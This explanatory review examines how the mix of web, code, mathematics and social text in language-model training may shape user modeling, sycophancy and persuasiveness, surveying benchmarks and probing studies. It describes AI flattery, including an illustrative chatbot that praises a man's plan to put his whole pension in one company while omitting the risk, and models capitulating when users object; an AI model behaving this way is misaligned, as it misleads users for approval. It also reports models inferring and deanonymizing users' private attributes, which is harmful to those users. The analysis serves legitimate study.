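# How the Mix of Training Data Shapes a Language Model's Ability to Model, Flatter and Persuade Its Users

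## User modeling, flattery, persuasion and the training mix

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict what comes next in text by training on a very large amount of it. Most of that text comes from web pages, including forum quarrels, advice columns, short stories and interviews, where people write to and about each other. Developers add academic papers, program code, mathematics, reference works and a growing amount of text generated by other models. They decide how much of each kind to include, mostly to improve the model's performance on mathematics, coding and factual questions. The same decision may also affect how well the finished model works out what its users are like, how readily it flatters them, and how far it can change their minds.

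Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has spent a year teaching himself to invest, that his wife calls him reckless, and that he is about to move his whole pension into one company's shares. He asks whether the plan is sound. He moves the money after the model replies that a year of study has given him better judgment than most amateurs, that the plan is sound, and that the company's full order book makes it safer than his wife thinks.

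The man never wrote that he was proud of teaching himself or that he wanted an ally, but the reply suits someone like that. **User modeling** is inferring a user's traits, knowledge, beliefs, mood or intentions from what they write, and using the inference in the reply. **Sycophancy**, or flattery, is telling users what they want to hear, by agreeing, praising them or giving in, in ways that make the reply less accurate or candid. Here, the reply left out the warning that a pension invested in one company can be lost if the company fails. It is harder to tell whether the model persuaded the man, because he was leaning that way before he asked. **Persuasiveness** therefore means the measured change in people's opinions caused by reading the model's output or talking to it, compared with a control group, which a single conversation can't establish.

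The inference is harmless by itself. A model that noticed that the man could read a balance sheet might have skipped the basics and gone straight to the danger of holding one stock. A model that praised every user's plan would flatter him without inferring anything. User modeling is at its core an ability, so tests of it have right answers, whereas sycophancy is a tendency, and tests of it count how often a model behaves sycophantically. A change in training data could increase either one without affecting the other.

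The tendency includes deference, which is moving toward a view the user has stated, and capitulation, which is abandoning an earlier answer when the user objects. The model would have capitulated if it had warned the man about his pension and then withdrawn the warning when he objected.

Researchers disagree about what counts as sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether they concern the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether they are open or subtle. Forty-four of the papers covered open agreement with a user's factual error, while only one covered quietly lowering standards to suit a user's supposed competence. The same team surveyed 106 experts, who nearly all thought sycophancy was a significant problem but disagreed about the subtle, person-directed kinds, such as softened feedback.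 Most of the evidence on sycophancy is therefore about models giving way on facts, which was only part of what happened in the case of the man with the pension.

### What text enters at each stage

Most developers now follow a similar training sequence, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training, with extra stages in some recipes. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute released the data for every stage.

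Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large collection of text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, papers, code and mathematics. They left out ready-made chats and question-answer pairs, partly because such data have an outsized effect on test scores and would make it harder to compare other sources.

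Mid-training is a shorter stage on selected data that often includes instructions and worked answers. For Olmo 3 it ran to 100 billion tokens, of which mathematics and code made up about 39% and web pages about 27%. Models had generated or rewritten well over half of the data. The team also took posts and comments from academically relevant Reddit forums and had GPT-4o mini turn them into multiple-choice questions, which made up 5.9% of the stage. This conversion keeps the substance of what people wrote but removes the back-and-forth between them. After a further short stage on long documents, the result is a base model, which continues text but is not yet an assistant.

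Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model on example prompts paired with the replies an assistant should give. The SFT set for Olmo 3's chat version holds about 2.15 million prompts. About 302,000 (14%) come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Coding and mathematics make up about 28%, and the rest covers tool use, logic puzzles, safety and other tasks. The Olmo team replaced replies written by older models such as GPT-3.5 with replies from GPT-4.1.

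Preference training then pushes the model toward replies that people or other models preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a scoring model on such choices and then train the assistant to score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a scoring model. Olmo 3 used DPO on about 260,000 prompts, and no person chose between the replies. In many pairs, the "better" reply came from a large model and the "worse" one from a small model of the same family. GPT-4.1 judged the replies in other pairs. Olmo 3 then went through a final round of reinforcement learning on chat, mathematics, code and following precise instructions.

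So in this recipe, nearly all the text people wrote for other people is in the pretraining data. In later stages, people appear mainly as users writing requests to a machine.

### The mixture as a set of weights

A data mixture is the set of proportions in which different kinds of text are sampled during training. For *n* kinds of text, it is a list of non-negative weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ that sum to 1. With a budget of *T* tokens, the model trains on wᵢ × *T* tokens of kind *i*. The table below shows the Dolma 3 mix, on which the institute pretrained Olmo 3. Its "Share of collected pool" column gives each source's share of all the data the team had collected and cleaned before weighting.

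| Kind of text | Share of collected pool | Share of training mix | Tokens in mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 87.4% | 76.1% | 4.51 trillion |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 805 billion |
| Program code | 1.5% | 6.89% | 409 billion |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.56% | 152 billion |
| arXiv papers | 0.2% | 0.86% | 50.8 billion |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 2.51 billion |

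The developers caused the gap between the two share columns. Ettinger and colleagues trained many very small models, each on a different random mixture, and fitted a formula that predicts test performance from each source's share of the mixture. They then used the formula to find the mixture with the best predicted average, while limiting how often any source could repeat. The tests covered science questions, other multiple-choice questions, short written answers, mathematics and code. They didn't cover flattery or persuasion, so any effect the mixture has on those two is a side effect.

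Other open recipes use different proportions. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous Olmo generation, describes a mix with over 95% web data. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares four mixtures, including those of the small open model SmolLM3, with 15% code and mathematics, and Marin, with about 7%. Its formula has three weights, for natural language, code and mathematics.

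A single weight for natural language is too coarse for this question, and so is the Dolma 3 table, which has no separate line for dialogue, fiction or social media. The table counts them in the 76.1% that is web text, along with recipes, product pages and news. *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) sorts the web pages and PDFs more finely, by 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 bins such as "Social Life" in the form of a question-and-answer forum. The web share of a corpus is a poor measure of its social share. Within the web text, the Olmo team's optimized weights strongly favoured science and software topics. The team's quality filter may also favour some kinds of social writing over others, because it was trained partly on chatbot conversations and a Reddit forum of simple explanations as examples of good text.

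The weights of the sources in a training mix must sum to one, so raising one means lowering others. If Dolma 3 stayed at 5.93 trillion tokens and its share of code doubled from 6.89% to 13.78%, 409 billion tokens of other text would have to be removed. Web pages would fall from 76.1% to about 70.5%, a loss of roughly 330 billion tokens, if everything else shrank in proportion, and to 69.2% if only web pages were cut. The result of an experiment that adds code therefore also depends on which text it removes. Training for longer avoids removing text, but the model then sees more text in total, which can also change its scores. Mathematical web pages are also scarce. Dolma 3 already contains them about four and a half times over on average, so giving them more weight would add repetition but no new text.

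### What the tests measure

Researchers mostly measure user modeling with tests of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what another agent believes, wants or feels. *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) has 38,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. In one, Jordan leans toward Tracy to tell her a secret, and the model must choose the reason (so that nobody else can hear). *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) treats SocialIQA as a partial test of theory of mind, since the questions cover the intentions and reactions of the people involved. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *ToMBench*, which covers a broader range of tasks about mental states, in response to the narrow scope, subjective scoring and leaked questions of earlier tests. The questions in both tests are about characters in a story, not the beliefs of the model's user, so a good score is only indirect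 evidence of user modeling.

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a model changes its answers to mathematical and medical questions when challenged. It uses four strengths of challenge, which *FIGS* (2026), a later benchmark, describes as cumulative: plain contradiction, then a claim of expertise, then a justification, then an invented citation. *SycEval* calls a switch from right to wrong "regressive" and a switch from wrong to right "progressive", and counts both toward the overall rate. The regressive rate is the more relevant one for flattery, since a progressive switch corrects a mistake. *SycEval* does not count cases where the model praises the user but keeps its answer.

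SycEval scores also need careful interpretation. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the benchmark, found that moving an instruction about output format changes how often models give in when challenged. The audited models gave in at every strength of challenge, so the behaviour is real, but a gap of a few points between two models could come from the prompt template as easily as from their training data.

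The Perez opinion questions, named after the researcher Ethan Perez, measure deference where no answer is correct. As Yang and colleagues describe them, each gives a user's biography and core beliefs, then asks a two-choice question about politics, philosophy or language research. The score is the share of replies that match the user's beliefs. If users' views are evenly balanced, a model that ignores the biography will match about half the time. This test mixes ability with tendency more than the others, because a model has to connect the biography to the question before it can defer, so a low score may reflect either candour or a failure to make that connection.

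*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies sycophancy in advice. It defines social sycophancy as excessively preserving the user's face, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for a person's desired self-image. Three measures score whether a reply validates the user's feelings, avoids clear guidance, or accepts a doubtful premise. Each score is the model's rate minus the rate among human replies to the same prompts, so zero means the model is as affirming as people are. For one set of prompts that has no human replies, the paper subtracts a flat 50% instead. A fourth measure presents each side of the same quarrel in turn and counts how often the model absolves both parties. Many of the human replies come from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where strangers judge each other's conduct, so the standard of candour comes partly from social media.

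These tests are not interchangeable. Ye and colleagues point out that SycEval ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model, while ELEPHANT ranks it as the least. The difference in models may explain part of this, since SycEval used Gemini 1.5 Pro and ELEPHANT used the smaller 1.5 Flash. But giving in to a user on a math problem is different enough from reassuring a bad parent that the reversal is not very surprising.

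Measuring a model's persuasiveness requires human participants. In a randomized persuasion trial, researchers randomly assign participants either to read or talk to a model that argues for a position, or to a control condition, such as a chat about something unrelated. Random assignment makes the groups similar in other respects. Everyone then rates their agreement with the position, and the effect is the first group's average rating minus the control group's. Detecting a small shift takes many participants, so these trials are an expensive way to compare dozens of candidate training mixtures.

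### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that more dialogue, fiction and social media in the training mix should make a model better at user modeling, more sycophantic and more persuasive, while more code, mathematics or simulation (text generated by running a formal process or an artificial world) should do the opposite. The reasoning is that a model can better predict what people write to each other if it has learned what they think and what pleases or moves them.

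The best evidence would come from data ablation, which means training otherwise matched models with one kind of data removed or changed. If the hypothesis is right, all three measures should rise with the share of social data, and by more than general competence does, and the differences should survive SFT and preference training. That last condition matters because people usually use the assistant, not the base model. Comparisons of released models are much weaker evidence, because they differ in size, budget and later training as well as in data mix.

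Several results would count against this claim. Scores might stay flat as the share of social text rises, or theory of mind might improve when code replaces web pages. More fiction might also improve user modeling while flattery depends on the SFT data regardless of the pretraining mix. The claim would then hold for user modeling but not for all three abilities. Because the mixture weights sum to one, a drop in user modeling after adding code would not show that code does harm, since the model may have lost the forum threads that the code displaced. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to hold the social text constant and let the code replace something else, such as academic PDFs.

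## Why human text might teach a model about people, and why it might not

Pretraining text has no labels for what its writers believed or wanted, so a model will learn about people from it only if that helps it predict the next word. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that it does. A large corpus contradicts itself because its writers disagree, but a single document usually comes from one person with fairly consistent beliefs and aims. Someone who starts listing evidence that rutabagas are sentient, for example, will probably make other unusual claims. A model that infers what sort of person is writing can therefore predict the rest of the document better than one that only knows what people write on average.

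Andreas tested this on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and a third believed both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with nothing to show who had written which article. Partway through a new article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. The network also used this information when it generated text. When Andreas set its starting state to the average for the first type of author, its output matched that type 89% of the time.

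Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. The activity of a single unit predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and setting that activity high or low changed the tone of the reviews the network generated. This is an easy case, though, because the author's attitude is clear in almost every line of a review.

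### What the inference is worth

During training, a model pays a cost of −log₂ *p* bits for each token, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose two types of author are equally common, and a sentence can continue with either "clearly" or "perhaps". The first type writes "clearly" 80% of the time and the second type 20%. The average cost of that word is then:

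- ignoring the author: −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit
- knowing the author: −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

So knowing the author saves about 0.28 bits on such a token. Most tokens don't depend on the author this much. If 30% of tokens do, the average saving over the whole text is 0.083 bits a token, and if only 3% do, it is 0.008.

In practice the model has to infer the author's type from earlier words. If there are two equally likely types, the author's type is one bit of information, so inferring it adds at most one bit to the model's total loss, compared with knowing it from the start. Over a hundred tokens that depend on the type, the total loss is 100 bits if the model ignores the author, 72 if it knows the type, and at most about 73 if it infers it. In a post with only three such tokens, inferring the type reduces the loss by about 0.24 bits, whereas knowing it would reduce the loss by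 0.83. Inferring the author therefore helps most in long, opinionated documents by one person. Social text doesn't always fit that description, since a forum thread may change authors every few lines.

Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022), in *Human Language Modeling*, measured something close to this saving on Facebook posts and tweets from about 100,000 people. They trained one version of GPT-2 on single posts and another that also carried forward a summary of the same person's earlier posts. Perplexity (2 raised to the average number of bits needed per token) was 48.5 for the first version and 26.1 for the second on posts by people neither had seen, a difference of about 0.9 bits a token. This difference is better read as an upper limit, because earlier posts also reveal topics and recent events, and the second version had more text to use.

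Some of the improvement in prediction also comes from style. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) reports training a separate GPT-2 model on each of eight authors. Each model predicted its own author's unseen writing best. Models trained only on function words, such as "the" and "of", still learned some of each author's patterns. Such habits help with prediction but reveal very little about what the author believes.

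If a model learns to infer hidden facts about a text because they help it predict the text, then a model that is given those facts should learn less. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested this with artificial sentences from 32 hidden grammars. Some of their models saw labels for the grammar in front of half of their training sentences, and others saw none. Without labels at test time, both groups predicted the next token about equally well on average. But given only the first five tokens of a sentence, the models trained with the more detailed labels identified the grammar no better than chance. They also completed these short openings grammatically at most 7% of the time, compared with 81% for the models trained without labels. The gap mostly closed with longer openings.

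Grammars differ from people, but the result fits Andreas's argument, and it means that models with similar average prediction loss can differ greatly in inference. Developers have a reason to supply such labels, because putting a document's web address in front of it can speed up pretraining by as much as 33%, according to *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). But that method drops the addresses at the end of training.

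Ordinary pretraining also shuffles its documents, so it does little to teach a model to connect two texts by the same person. Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the author's earlier writing along with the text being analyzed. Classifiers built on the model's internal state got better at predicting the author's age and occupation, but slightly worse at all six tasks about a single text, such as predicting the star rating of a review. After the team trained the model further on 889 million tokens of posts, reviews and books, grouped by author, the earlier writing helped on all eight tasks. Training on the same corpus without the grouping worked less well, so the arrangement of human text mattered as well as its amount.

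### Share and quantity

The hypothesis is about the share of social text, but even a small share of a very large corpus is a lot of text. One percent of a 6-trillion-token corpus, roughly the size of Olmo 3's, is 60 billion tokens, more than sixty times what the Stony Brook team used to change how an 8-billion-parameter model handles an author's history. If learning about people takes a fixed amount of text, cutting the social share from 30% to 3% might make no difference, because 180 billion tokens would remain.

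The amount of training text may no longer be what limits a model's ability to reason about people. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 open models a false-belief test. In a typical story, Sean puts a book in a box and leaves, Anna moves it to a basket, and the model has to predict where Sean will look. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size, while the number of training tokens had no significant effect. But the token count included all training text, not just text about people.

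*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a data source's share of the training mix matters in its own right. The researchers mixed invented biographies into web text and counted how many facts their models memorized. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing when biographies made up 25% or less of the mix, and improved steadily only above 30%. Longer training didn't help. At a 20% share, accuracy stayed near zero even after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

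Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training uses it where it reduces the average loss most. Each biography helps only when that person comes up, so when biographies fall below some share of the training data, using the capacity for other text reduces the loss more. That threshold is lower for larger models. By the same logic, a model too small to learn an inference that reduces the loss by 0.008 bits a token may still learn one that reduces it by 0.083.

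However, biographies are close to a worst case. A model has to store each fact separately, whereas inferring the author is a general skill that helps it predict many documents, so the threshold for that skill is probably much lower. Gu and colleagues did find a similar jump for one skill, calculating the slope of a line, so skills can have thresholds too. The share of a kind of text in the training mix probably matters most for small models, and its quantity for large ones. This is a problem for data ablations, which researchers can rarely afford to run on large models.

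### What people leave out when they write

Even a huge amount of human text may lack the information most useful for learning about people. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* argues that news articles, books and encyclopedias are poor sources for learning social reasoning because their authors write for a general audience. Writers leave out what they expect readers to know already, including much everyday social knowledge. The text also doesn't record what the writer decided not to say. If someone asks where Taylor lives and hears "somewhere in the U.S.", the vague answer suggests that the person answering doesn't know or doesn't want to tell. To learn to make that inference, a model has to know which more precise answers were available.

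Such text also contains no reaction from a listener, so a model learns from a confusing paragraph the same way as from a clear one. Stories mostly describe the main character's thoughts, and GPT-3 showed a matching weakness in 2022, scoring 5 to 15 points higher on SocialIQA questions about the main person in a situation than on questions about the others. The paper that reported this suggests that pronouns could explain part of the gap, since writers use them more for main characters.

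This objection is weaker for forum threads and dialogue, where people reply to, misunderstand and correct each other. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* itself proposes dialogue as a possible remedy. The objection therefore applies more to human text in general than to the hypothesis, which is about particular kinds of human text.

Later results suggest that the omissions make learning harder but not impossible. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), Trott, Jones and colleagues found that GPT-3 got 74.5% of their false-belief stories right, against 82.7% for attentive human participants, even though GPT-3 had seen more language than anyone hears in a lifetime. GPT-4 later solved about as many such stories as six-year-olds do, according to experiments reviewed in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). The same review describes how fragile this ability could be. In one classic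 story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly believes there is chocolate inside. When the researcher Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often failed to recognize that the person could now see the popcorn.

The 2026 test of 41 models also helps show what a model can learn from language statistics and what it can't learn so easily. Both people and models more often expect a false belief after "John thinks the book is in the…" than after "John looks for the book in the…", plausibly because people seldom write that someone thinks something when it is true. The size of this bias in people was well within the range across models. But people were far more sensitive than any of the models to whether the character had seen the book move.

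### Predicting people and adapting to them

User modeling includes applying what the model has inferred about a user to its reply, and reading about people may not teach a model to do that. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) had language models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. Llama-2 70B predicted the opponent's next move with 96.8% accuracy but often didn't play the move that beats it. It averaged 0.97 points a round less than the best possible play, and random play would average 1 point less.

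The chat version of the same model was worse at predicting (92.1%) and slightly better at playing (0.86 points short). The smaller Llama-2 models changed in the same direction. The drop in prediction is clear, but the margins of error for playing overlap at every size, so the improvement could be noise. If the improvement is real, playing, the skill that matters most to a user, depends more on later training than on the pretraining mix.

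These are old models, but newer ones show a similar gap on harder problems. *EnactToM* (2026) tests agents that have to coordinate in a simulated environment. On its hard tasks, seven frontier models answered an average of 45% of questions about beliefs correctly, but none completed any task reliably across repeated runs. Coordination takes planning as well as social insight, so the failures can't all come from not adapting to a partner. Still, a data ablation that measures only question answering could miss most of the effect that changing the training mix has on user modeling.

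### Code and mathematics have readers too

People also write code and mathematics for each other, which weakens the hypothesis's assumption that these are the opposite of social text. A programmer adds a comment where the next person is likely to get confused, and a mathematician leaves out steps of a proof that readers can fill in. A model could better predict both kinds of text by inferring the author's skill and intended audience.

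Code may also teach a model to keep track of changing facts, which reasoning about beliefs requires. To work out where Sean will look for his book, a model has to track where the book is, who was in the room and what each person saw, much as it would track the variables in a program. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, tested how much of the difficulty comes from this tracking. They had GPT-4o translate each story into a formal list of events, ran the list through a program that updated the state of the world, and gave the result back to GPT-4o to answer the question.

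| Accuracy on theory-of-mind questions | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reasoning in words | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| With a formal list of events | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| With the program tracking the state as well | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| People | 82.5% | 93.5% |

Yi and colleagues conclude that low scores on such benchmarks mainly reflect unreliable parsing and tracking. Their results fit that conclusion, although the translation into events contributed more than the tracking did. But the program's hand-written rules also recorded which characters had seen an object or heard a remark. Knowing what someone has seen is a large part of knowing what they believe, so the program did some of the social reasoning too. The team also examined 40 of the remaining errors and found that 27 were failures to reason about beliefs or hypothetical situations from a correct record of events. Code could plausibly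 help a model with parsing and tracking, though only experiments that vary the amount of code can settle that. It is less obvious how code would help with the reasoning.

Social skills may share a common core that text about people trains more directly. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, found a correlation of 0.68 across 48 models between theory-of-mind scores and scores on understanding what people mean beyond their literal words. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted that understanding better than two tests of general language ability did. But neither test measures general reasoning, so the correlation may partly reflect some models being better at most things.

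### Ability, flattery and persuasion could depend on different data

Even if Andreas is right, the argument implies only that human text makes a model better at inferring what people are like. A model needs enough examples of people writing in different ways to learn this, but beyond some point more examples may add little.

Flattery depends on which reply a model gives by default, so the share of each kind of text in the training data should affect it directly. Suppose that 90% of replies on a supportive forum praise the poster's plan, against 30% on a critical one. A model trained on equal amounts of both, with no clue about which forum a post comes from, should assign praise a probability of 60%. Tripling the weight of the supportive forum should raise that to 75%. The model can write both kinds of reply in either case. Adding social text could therefore make a model less flattering if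 the text came from people who criticize each other freely.

Andreas gives an example of a model's default behavior changing a lot while its ability stays the same. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people online often answer wrongly, models gave truthful answers about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt. This rose to 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. With the ordinary prompt, larger models were wrong more often than small ones, so a model that predicts human text better can also imitate human mistakes better. SFT and preference training are largely meant to change such defaults, so they affect flattery more directly than they affect the ability to infer.

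Most documents don't record whether they persuaded anyone, so a model can learn from human writing what arguments look like more easily than it can learn which ones worked. The clearest exceptions are discussions in which a person comes back to say that an argument changed their mind, and these probably make up a tiny part of any corpus. A model may persuade people mainly by knowing relevant facts, in which case reference works and academic papers could matter more than conversation.

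## Comparisons of released models

If predicting human text teaches a model to infer what a writer is like, released models should be able to do so from ordinary posts. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested nine models on comments from 520 Reddit users in *Beyond Memorization*. They read the comments and labeled eight attributes, such as age, income and location, where the text gave enough evidence. GPT-4's first guess matched those labels 85.5% of the time. In one example, a commuter complains about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 guesses that they live in Melbourne, where drivers use that maneuver. After a commercial anonymizer removed the place names it could find, GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right, down from 86%.

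The labels are careful readers' conclusions, which the users never confirmed, and the team chose forums where people were likely to reveal such information. GPT-4 therefore came close to human readers on text rich in clues, which is a much weaker result than correctly inferring 85% of the facts about a random stranger. Later systems collect far more information. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes GPT-4 agents that inferred an average of 86 attributes per Reddit user, and *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that models can link pseudonymous accounts to real identities better than older methods.

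Any effect of training data is hard to see in these results. Llama 2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion. Models in one family usually share most of their training data, so that gap probably comes from size. GPT-4 scored higher still, but OpenAI has not published its size or data mixture.

### Reading a user model from inside a chatbot

A chatbot may infer something about a user without mentioning it. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024; not the ToMBench team) used linear probes to look for such inferences inside Llama-2-Chat 13B. Linear probes are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer for each token).

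The team first had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write thousands of conversations, each with a user of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. To each conversation they added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the same with another attribute, and recorded the 5,120 activations at the last token. The probe then computes:

p = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)

Here the x's are the activations, the θ's are weights learned from the labeled conversations, and σ converts the sum into a probability that the user belongs to some group, such as adolescents. If the probe works on new conversations, the activations must contain enough information to identify the group from a weighted sum alone. At the best layers, the probes correctly classified about 94% to 98% of the held-out conversations.

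Chen and colleagues then pushed the activations in the direction that a probe associated with one group or its opposite. Across 30 questions per attribute, GPT-4 correctly matched the replies to the groups at least 93% of the time. Asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot normally suggested both direct and connecting flights. After a push toward low socioeconomic status, it replied that there were no direct flights.

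The high probe scores are weak evidence that the model represents its user. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on short sequences from the text of the same conversations, without looking inside any model, and it was 92% to 98% accurate. It probably did so well because the prompt for generating each conversation asked for text that reflected the user's attribute. Garg concludes that the probe scores neither establish nor rule out an internal user model. This objection doesn't apply to the steering results, which concern what the chatbot writes. However, those results show only that steering can make Llama-2-Chat write for a poor user, not that the model normally infers which users are poor.

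Real conversations reveal much less about users. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained probes on a small Gemma model to predict users' demographic groups in the Community Alignment Dataset. The probes beat simple baselines for most attributes, but their macro F1 (an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that counts every group equally) mostly stayed below 0.3. Results on synthetic conversations therefore probably overstate how much a model can infer about real users. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model's first guess about a personal attribute was right 76.5% of the time, but all 240 conversations were synthetic, and some attributes came up significantly more often in them than in an existing set of counseling dialogues.

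A model's beliefs about a user may also differ from the truth. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B real conversations and adversarial prompts, then asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user, such as their likely income. Probes trained with each model's answers as labels predicted its answers about new conversations with a macro F1 of about 0.7. Probes trained on prompts with an explicit cue about the user reached 0.98 or more on similar prompts, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. So a probe that detects attributes users state explicitly may miss those the model infers from ordinary conversation.

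The 0.7 and 0.3 figures come from different models and conversations, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, the most likely interpretation is that chat models encode inferences about their users that a probe can recover, and that many of those inferences are wrong.

### Similar users in different models

Models from different developers seem to represent users quite similarly, which we wouldn't expect if the data mixture strongly shaped user modeling. *What Kind of User Are You?*, the follow-up by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reports directions for gender, age, education and socioeconomic status in several open-weight chatbots. Holmov and colleagues compared how their three models arrange users relative to each other and found an average similarity of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.01 for shuffled data. They also rotated one model's representation of a user into another model's.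 Where the two models had disagreed about the user, the second model's inference then changed to match the first's 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random rotation.

The average user also looked much the same in all three models: male, European, middle-income and apolitical. The models were not very confident about those traits. They were confident only that the user meant no harm, an assumption that affects how readily a model refuses a request. Holmov and colleagues think the conversations they used probably shaped this default profile. Many of the conversations came from WildChat, which is also in Olmo 3's SFT data, so OLMo-3-7B may have been trained on some of the conversations in the test.

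Models also respond to users in some similar ways. Yan, Wu and Le tested five models in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026). Cues that the user was Black or a child changed the replies of all five, while cues that the user was white changed none of them significantly. This may be because the models respond as if the user is white by default.

In *User awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told 24 models from six families exactly who the user was. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, 22 of the 24 reported less confidence that they would act as they had just said they would. At least 21 gave lower grades to a sample answer. Not every drop was statistically significant, but no model showed a significant increase. In a larger test of the Chinese model GLM-5.2,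 however, Askell had only the 45th-largest effect among 280 people, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest. The models rarely explained such shifts in their written reasoning, and Zhong and colleagues don't know what causes them.

Two explanations fit this agreement equally well. Models may need so little social text to learn to infer what people are like that all large models are trained on enough of it, as the previous section suggested. Or the mixture may matter a great deal, but the models agree because their developers all use similar mixtures. All of these models learned from large amounts of human writing, and there is no released model trained without it to use as a comparison.

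### False beliefs in 17 models

Theory-of-mind tests have known right answers. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on 192 versions of the kind of story that Trott and colleagues used. In one story, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study. Ed sees her do this in the true-belief versions but not in the false-belief ones. The story ends with either "Ed thinks the keys are in the…" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the…", and the model's answer is the location to which it assigns the higher probability. The order in which the story mentions the two places also varies, so a model can't do well by always picking the last one mentioned.

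The true-belief versions matter because a model that always names the original location would get every false-belief story right and every true-belief story wrong. Larger models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones. The table shows the OLMo 2 models after pretraining and before any SFT. Its last column is the unweighted average of the other four, and guessing would score 50%.

| OLMo 2 size | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" | Average |
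|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25.0% | 29.2% | 77.1% | 75.0% | 51.6% |
| 7B | 4.2% | 56.2% | 100% | 68.8% | 57.3% |
| 13B | 54.2% | 93.8% | 89.6% | 18.8% | 64.1% |
| 32B | 83.3% | 97.9% | 75.0% | 35.4% | 72.9% |

Between the smallest model and the largest, accuracy rises from 27% to 91% on the false-belief stories, but the average over all the stories rises by only 21 points. Taken alone, the false-belief improvement resembles a child's development. The 32-billion-parameter model usually answers incorrectly when Ed has watched Seana move the keys and the question uses the word "thinks" to describe his belief about where they are.

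Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute this to the word "thinks", which people seldom write about a true belief. To test this, they averaged the difference in OLMo 2 7B's activations between the "thinks" and "goes to get" versions of a set of stories, then added that average to the model's activations on a new story. This made the model better at false-belief stories that didn't contain "thinks" and worse at the matching true-belief stories.

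This is a pattern in how people use a verb. A model learns it from human text and can apply it without working out what Ed saw. More social text might strengthen this habit as well as reasoning about beliefs. Both gains would then look like better theory of mind in a data ablation that scored only false-belief stories.

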